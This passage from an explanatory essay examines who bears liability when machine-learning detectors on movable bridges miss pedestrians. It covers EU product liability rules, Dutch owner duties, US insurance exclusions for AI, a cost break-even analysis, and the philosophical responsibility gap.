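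Under the guidance, owners should understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They should ask suppliers where a product contains AI and test it outside the live system first. They should also be able to bypass it and run the equipment by hand, and make sure staff keep the skills to do so. The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for safety and think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

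That last piece of advice is sensible for a bridge. Giving a text-producing model access to a drawbridge would be a strange design, and an attacker might be able to manipulate the model through its inputs. The harder case is a small image detector that can only block a movement. It carries far less risk, and the guidance does not reject it, but gives no figure for acceptable misses.

The guidance is voluntary, but like a voluntary design standard, it could still matter in an American negligence case. If a detector reported a bridge span clear while a cyclist was on it, the family's lawyer could ask whether the city had tested the system offline, kept a way to bypass it and put a trained person in charge. A city in Montana might answer that it had obeyed the state's act by writing the required policy, but a jury could still find that a careful owner would have done more.

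## Europe's new product liability rules and the limits of insurance

A supplier can comply with the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and still have to pay for an accident under liability law, part of which is about to change in Europe. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and some damage to property, whether or not they were careless. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, the new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

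The new product liability rules should cover a detector that South Holland buys for its 2027 pilots, because whether they apply normally depends on when the supplier sold that particular unit. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts further units of a model that was already on sale.

### Software as a product

The 1985 directive defined products as movable things, plus electricity. A camera with built-in software clearly qualified, but lawyers disagreed about standalone software delivered over a network. The new directive lists software as a product however the customer gets it, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

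Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects, which matters because many image detectors start from open-source code.

In law, a movable is anything that isn't land or permanently fixed to it, so even a bridge with moving spans is an immovable. The bridge as a whole is therefore probably not a product under the directive, but its motors, controller and detector are, even after installation.

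### Who counts as the manufacturer

The company that makes the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component. The first is in principle liable for all the product's defects and the second only for those that its component causes, according to the Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026), a set of answers to parliament about the bill that puts the directive into Dutch law. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative.

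A component maker can also avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received. A software company would use this defence if the integrator, which connects the detector to the bridge's controls, had pointed the camera at the setting sun.

An owner can also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use in the course of a commercial activity. The preamble treats products made for a publicly funded service as having an economic character, so a province that writes its own detection software could still count as a manufacturer even if it argues that running a bridge is a public task.

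### Updates and retraining

Manufacturers could previously avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect is in software the manufacturer still controls, and the ability to send updates counts as control. If an August update makes a detector worse at recognising people under umbrellas, the manufacturer can't escape liability by proving that the version it delivered in March worked properly. The defence also fails if the defect is due to the lack of an update needed for safety.

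This gives suppliers a reason to sell detectors that they can't update. The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, and the Dutch government points to other European laws for that requirement. A detector with no outside connection is harder to hack, but an owner should ask who will fix it when it starts failing to detect people.

Someone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent and puts it back into use counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law defines a substantial modification, as the Machinery Regulation does, that definition applies. Otherwise the directive's own test applies, which is similar but also requires a change to the product's performance, purpose or type. The Dutch government's example is someone who uses modified software to remove the speed limiter from an electric bicycle.

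Retraining may be a more common case. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on a company's own data could count as a substantial modification. A city that retrained a detector on images of its own bridge, without asking the supplier, could then be liable as the manufacturer.

Liability normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. A substantial modification restarts the period, but an ordinary update does not. Bridge equipment often lasts longer than ten years. The cameras in Milwaukee were about 14 years old when Richard Dujardin died, so a product claim over them would have been too late in Europe as well.

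### What the injured person has to prove

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable use, which under the preamble includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. A supplier should therefore expect some pedestrians to stop in the wrong place.

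If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm, and a detector that looks for people on a bridge span is much the same kind of product. A single miss doesn't automatically make the detector defective, but it is stronger evidence of a defect than it would be in Wisconsin.

Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that a non-specialist can understand. The court has to protect trade secrets and keep the order proportionate. It must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

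- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The preamble includes a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

If a bridge lifted in daylight with someone standing in the middle, a claimant would call it an obvious malfunction. The supplier would answer that an occasional failure to detect someone is not a malfunction. Courts could reasonably accept either argument.

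A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

For someone in the Dujardins' position, this could save much of the cost of hiring experts to test a detector on dark clothing. But the directive regulates disclosure only between the parties to the lawsuit. The bridge's owner will probably have the logs and camera images, and if the claimant sues only the supplier, national law determines whether the owner has to hand them over.

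### Defects that nobody could have found

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Because the test applies for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, a supplier that can still send updates has to keep up with research.

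The directive lets member states exclude this defence, but the Dutch government decided to keep it so that fear of unforeseeable defects would not stop companies from developing new products.

The defence would probably not help the supplier of a bridge detector much. Engineers already know that learned detectors can miss people in unusual light or clothing. The supplier could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular miss, but the claimant would reply that a test with a man in a dark suit crossing the bridge could have revealed the weakness. The defence is more plausible for a type of failure that researchers had never described.

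### Countries that will miss the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported in June that only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other states had published drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October. German market surveillance authorities will have to disclose relevant information as well, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a press release from the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the parliamentary group of one of the governing parties.

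Other countries are late. Sweden's act has a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

The Dutch government sent its bill to parliament in February 2026. Rijksoverheid's *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten* (2026) explains that the bill copies the directive's rules into the Civil Code and takes effect once both chambers have passed it. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?*, a consumer article from 30 November, gives 9 December as the start date, but it is unclear whether both chambers had passed the bill by then.

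A delay would affect anyone injured by a product sold in the meantime. Under EU law, a person generally can't enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. People can sometimes enforce a directive directly against a public body, so a province that had made its own detector might face claims under the directive before its supplier did.

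Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products, with a final report due in late 2027.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The directive would have helped people sue the users of AI as well as its makers.

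The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), it formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of the year, amid wider concern in Europe about over-regulation. National law still governs claims against careless users of AI.

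For bridges, the directive's withdrawal matters most where the owner is liable only for fault. If an owner ignored the supplier's instructions by running a detector in fog, and it missed a pedestrian, the claimant would have to prove that it would have detected the pedestrian in clear weather. The directive might have let the court presume this. The withdrawal matters less in the Netherlands, where owners have a stricter duty.

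### What a Dutch owner owes

Article 6:174 of the Dutch Civil Code makes the possessor of a structure liable for harm that results when the structure falls short of the standards one may expect in the circumstances and endangers people or property. For a public road, including its equipment, the public authority that maintains the road is liable. This rule should therefore cover a bridge that carries a public road, along with its barriers and signals.

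The article covers the condition of the structure, which does not include an operator's carelessness. If an operator raises a sound bridge without looking, the victim has to rely on ordinary fault, and the employer is liable for the operator's mistake. If a detector fails to register the victim, however, the victim can argue that the bridge's own equipment was defective. Automation could therefore make a Dutch owner strictly liable where it was previously liable only for carelessness.

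The owner is not always liable. Courts consider how likely the danger was and what precautions the owner could reasonably have taken. The owner is also not liable if it would not have been at fault even had it known of the danger as soon as it arose. This exception might apply if lightning knocked out a camera two seconds before the span lifted, although the victim would argue that the camera failure should have kept the span down.

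Under a neighbouring article on defective movable things, victims generally have to claim against the manufacturer when a product defect caused the harm. Article 6:174 has no such rule, so an injured pedestrian can sue the owner and leave the owner to recover the money from the supplier. She can also sue the owner for ordinary fault, such as ignoring near misses. The new directive leaves both kinds of claim intact.

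### A bridge that lifts with a pedestrian on it

Suppose a Dutch province relies on a machine-learning detector to determine whether a bridge is clear. One evening the bridge lifts with a woman on it, and her injuries cost her €1 million. She was not at fault. The detector missed her in low sun, the integrator had mounted the camera facing west, and the province had ignored two near misses in the log. A court finds the software maker 50% responsible, the integrator 30% and the province 20%.

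Each party liable to the woman owes her the full amount, regardless of these percentages, and whoever pays can then claim contributions from the others. Contracts can limit those claims. Suppose the province agreed to cap the integrator's liability to it at €200,000, and the integrator gave up its right to recover money from the software maker, a small company. The directive expressly permits such a waiver if the software maker is small enough.

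Under the old rules, if the court doesn't accept the software as a product and the woman can't prove its maker was negligent, the software maker owes her nothing. The integrator is liable for the software as part of its finished system, so its share is 80%.

| Rules | Whom she sues | Province pays | Integrator pays | Software maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Province | €800,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
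| Old | Integrator | €200,000 | €800,000 | €0 |
| New | Province | €300,000 | €200,000 | €500,000 |
| New | Integrator | €200,000 | €800,000 | €0 |
| New | Software maker | €200,000 | €300,000 | €500,000 |

The woman gets €1 million in every row. The new rules give her a third party to sue and make the evidence easier to get, but in this case the province benefits more. She would probably sue the province, because it is strictly liable and can certainly pay. The province could then recover half the damages from the software maker, reducing its loss from €800,000 to €300,000. The two have no contract, so there is no contractual cap on what the province can recover.

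The final split depends on whom she happens to sue, which is hard to defend as policy. In practice the defendants would probably bring each other into the case. The table is also based on a literal reading of the contracts, and a judge might read them less literally.

Under article 15 of the directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit what a liable manufacturer owes the injured person, and the preamble specifically rules out financial ceilings. A European version of the failed Wisconsin bill on traffic devices would conflict with the directive.

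Contracts also don't protect the province if the software maker goes bankrupt, in which case the province is back to paying €800,000. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who can't collect, but the Dutch government has declined to do so. Without a pool like the nuclear industry's, the province would want proof that its suppliers carry insurance.

### What insurers are excluding

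That proof may be harder to get, at least in the United States. Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026, ISO began offering three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, the ordinary insurance businesses carry against injuring people. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

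| Form | What it excludes, if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The ISO forms are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal in July had seen more insurers file to use the forms and expected rapid adoption, but also thought some insurers would prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. Verisk's vice president of liability did not know how many insurers were using the forms.

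It is uncertain whether the forms would exclude a bridge detector. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers a machine-based learning system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses". An insurer could call the detector's "span clear" output a response. The supplier would reply that "generative" and the listed examples, such as text and video, describe something different from a detector. American courts usually interpret an ambiguous exclusion in the policyholder's favor, so the supplier would have a good chance of winning.

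Suppliers of control systems should probably worry more about how the exclusion affects conventional software than about how it affects detectors. The examples in the definition include code, and the exclusion applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that courts often read broadly. If a programmer used an AI assistant to write an ordinary barrier interlock and it failed, the insurer could refuse to pay even though the bridge itself contained no AI. Suppliers increasingly write software this way.

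Claims against engineers over negligent design usually fall under professional liability insurance, which faces a different exclusion. Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and other types of policy, and it applies to the use or development of AI in general. If an engineering firm whose policy had such an exclusion recommended a learned detector, a family like the Dujardins might have no insurer to sue.

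Public owners are less directly affected, because many large American cities pay claims from their own budgets and smaller ones often belong to risk pools that write their own terms. But a city usually depends on its contractors' insurance, and a certificate showing that a contractor has general liability cover may not list the exclusions. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* alerts construction companies to the first form. A city buying a detector should ask to see the endorsements as well as the certificate.

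Insurers have little experience of bodily injury caused by AI. Most of the lawsuits that Insurance Journal describes concern matters such as copyright, privacy and statements to shareholders. Caution is still sensible, because an operator's mistake affects one bridge, while a bad update could make the same detector fail on a hundred bridges in the same week.

### How many deaths would cancel the savings?

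If damages were the main reason that owners keep operators, the expected cost of extra accidents would have to be close to the wages saved. A rough sum can test this:

break-even deaths per year = (wages saved − yearly cost of the automation) ÷ damages for one death

Staffing an American bridge around the clock costs $240,000 a year in wages. If the detector, its maintenance and the people who oversee it cost $100,000 a year, and the owner pays all the damages itself, the net saving is $140,000 a year.

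| Damages for one death | Extra deaths at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|
| $100,000, roughly what Milwaukee might owe under its cap | 1.4 a year |
| $2 million | One in 14 years |
| $10 million | One in 71 years |

Suppose a city with 20 staffed bridges has one such death in 20 years, or one per 400 bridge-years. With damages of $2 million per death, an automated bridge could have about 29 times that accident rate before damages outweighed the saving, or six to seven times the rate with damages of $10 million. An owner who considered only wages and damages would have automated many bridges already, and a city protected by a low cap on damages would have been among the first to do so.

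Damages alone therefore don't explain the reluctance. The small savings from automation may be a better explanation. If one remote operator already controls three bridges, each bridge's share of the wages is only $80,000, which is less than the assumed cost of the automation. Replacing that operator would lose money even without liability. Milwaukee's staff at Water Street controlled seven bridges.

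The sum also leaves out injuries, which can cost more than deaths. Dutch law entitles each close relative to a fixed payment of €12,500 to €20,000 for grief, and also covers funeral costs and lost financial support. The death of a pensioner might therefore cost an owner less than €100,000, while lifelong care for an injured 20-year-old could cost millions. The sum also omits legal fees, months with the bridge closed, a criminal investigation and the end of an elected official's career.

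Legal uncertainty may deter owners more than the amount they would probably have to pay. In a survey by the German industry association Bitkom, reported by Computer Weekly, 53% of companies named legal hurdles and uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI, more than named any other obstacle. The figure covers all kinds of legal problems and companies, so it is only weak evidence about bridge owners.

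A break-even point is also a poor safety standard, because under it a death counts as acceptable whenever the owner can afford it. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when deciding whether safety measures are worthwhile. At that value, the saving would justify at most one extra death in about 93 years.

The value placed on a death affects how much testing a detector needs. In the earlier illustration, 14 people a year are still on the span when the bridge is ready to lift. Assuming that every miss is fatal and that an operator would have missed nobody, the detector could miss one person in 200 if damages were $2 million per death. Testers could establish that rate with about 600 independent trials without a miss. At $13 million, the detector could miss only one person in 1,300, and testers would need about 3,900 such trials.

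### Is anyone responsible for what a machine learned?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a problem that compensation rules don't obviously solve. On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of their actions.

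One reply is that the law has never required that much control. Employers pay for employees' mistakes that they could not have prevented, and many legal systems make owners pay for harm done by their animals. The new directive takes the same approach. Under its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. In the invented case, the woman is compensated even if no one predicted that the detector would miss her.

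The premise about prediction is also weaker for a detector that doesn't change after training. Its maker can't tell which pedestrians it will miss, but tests can show roughly how many, and people decide to release it knowing this. Matthias' argument is stronger for a detector that keeps learning on the bridge, because earlier tests may no longer show how often it misses people.

The reply works for compensation but not for blame, because a serious criminal conviction generally requires personal fault. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes the gap that arises when people want to punish someone for a death that a robot caused, but there may be nobody who deserves punishment. The danger is that they then punish whoever was nearest, which is close to what Elish described.

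In November 2026, the Dutch politician Dassen called Dutch criminal law on AI and liability inadequate and asked the government for a framework setting out who is liable when AI models cause harm (*Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*, 2026). The Netherlands already largely has such a framework for compensation after a bridge accident. Criminal punishment would depend largely on whether prosecutors could show that a particular person had ignored a known danger, such as the near misses in the province's log. An owner could make this easier to prove by recording who approved the detector's test results and who has the authority to take it out of service.
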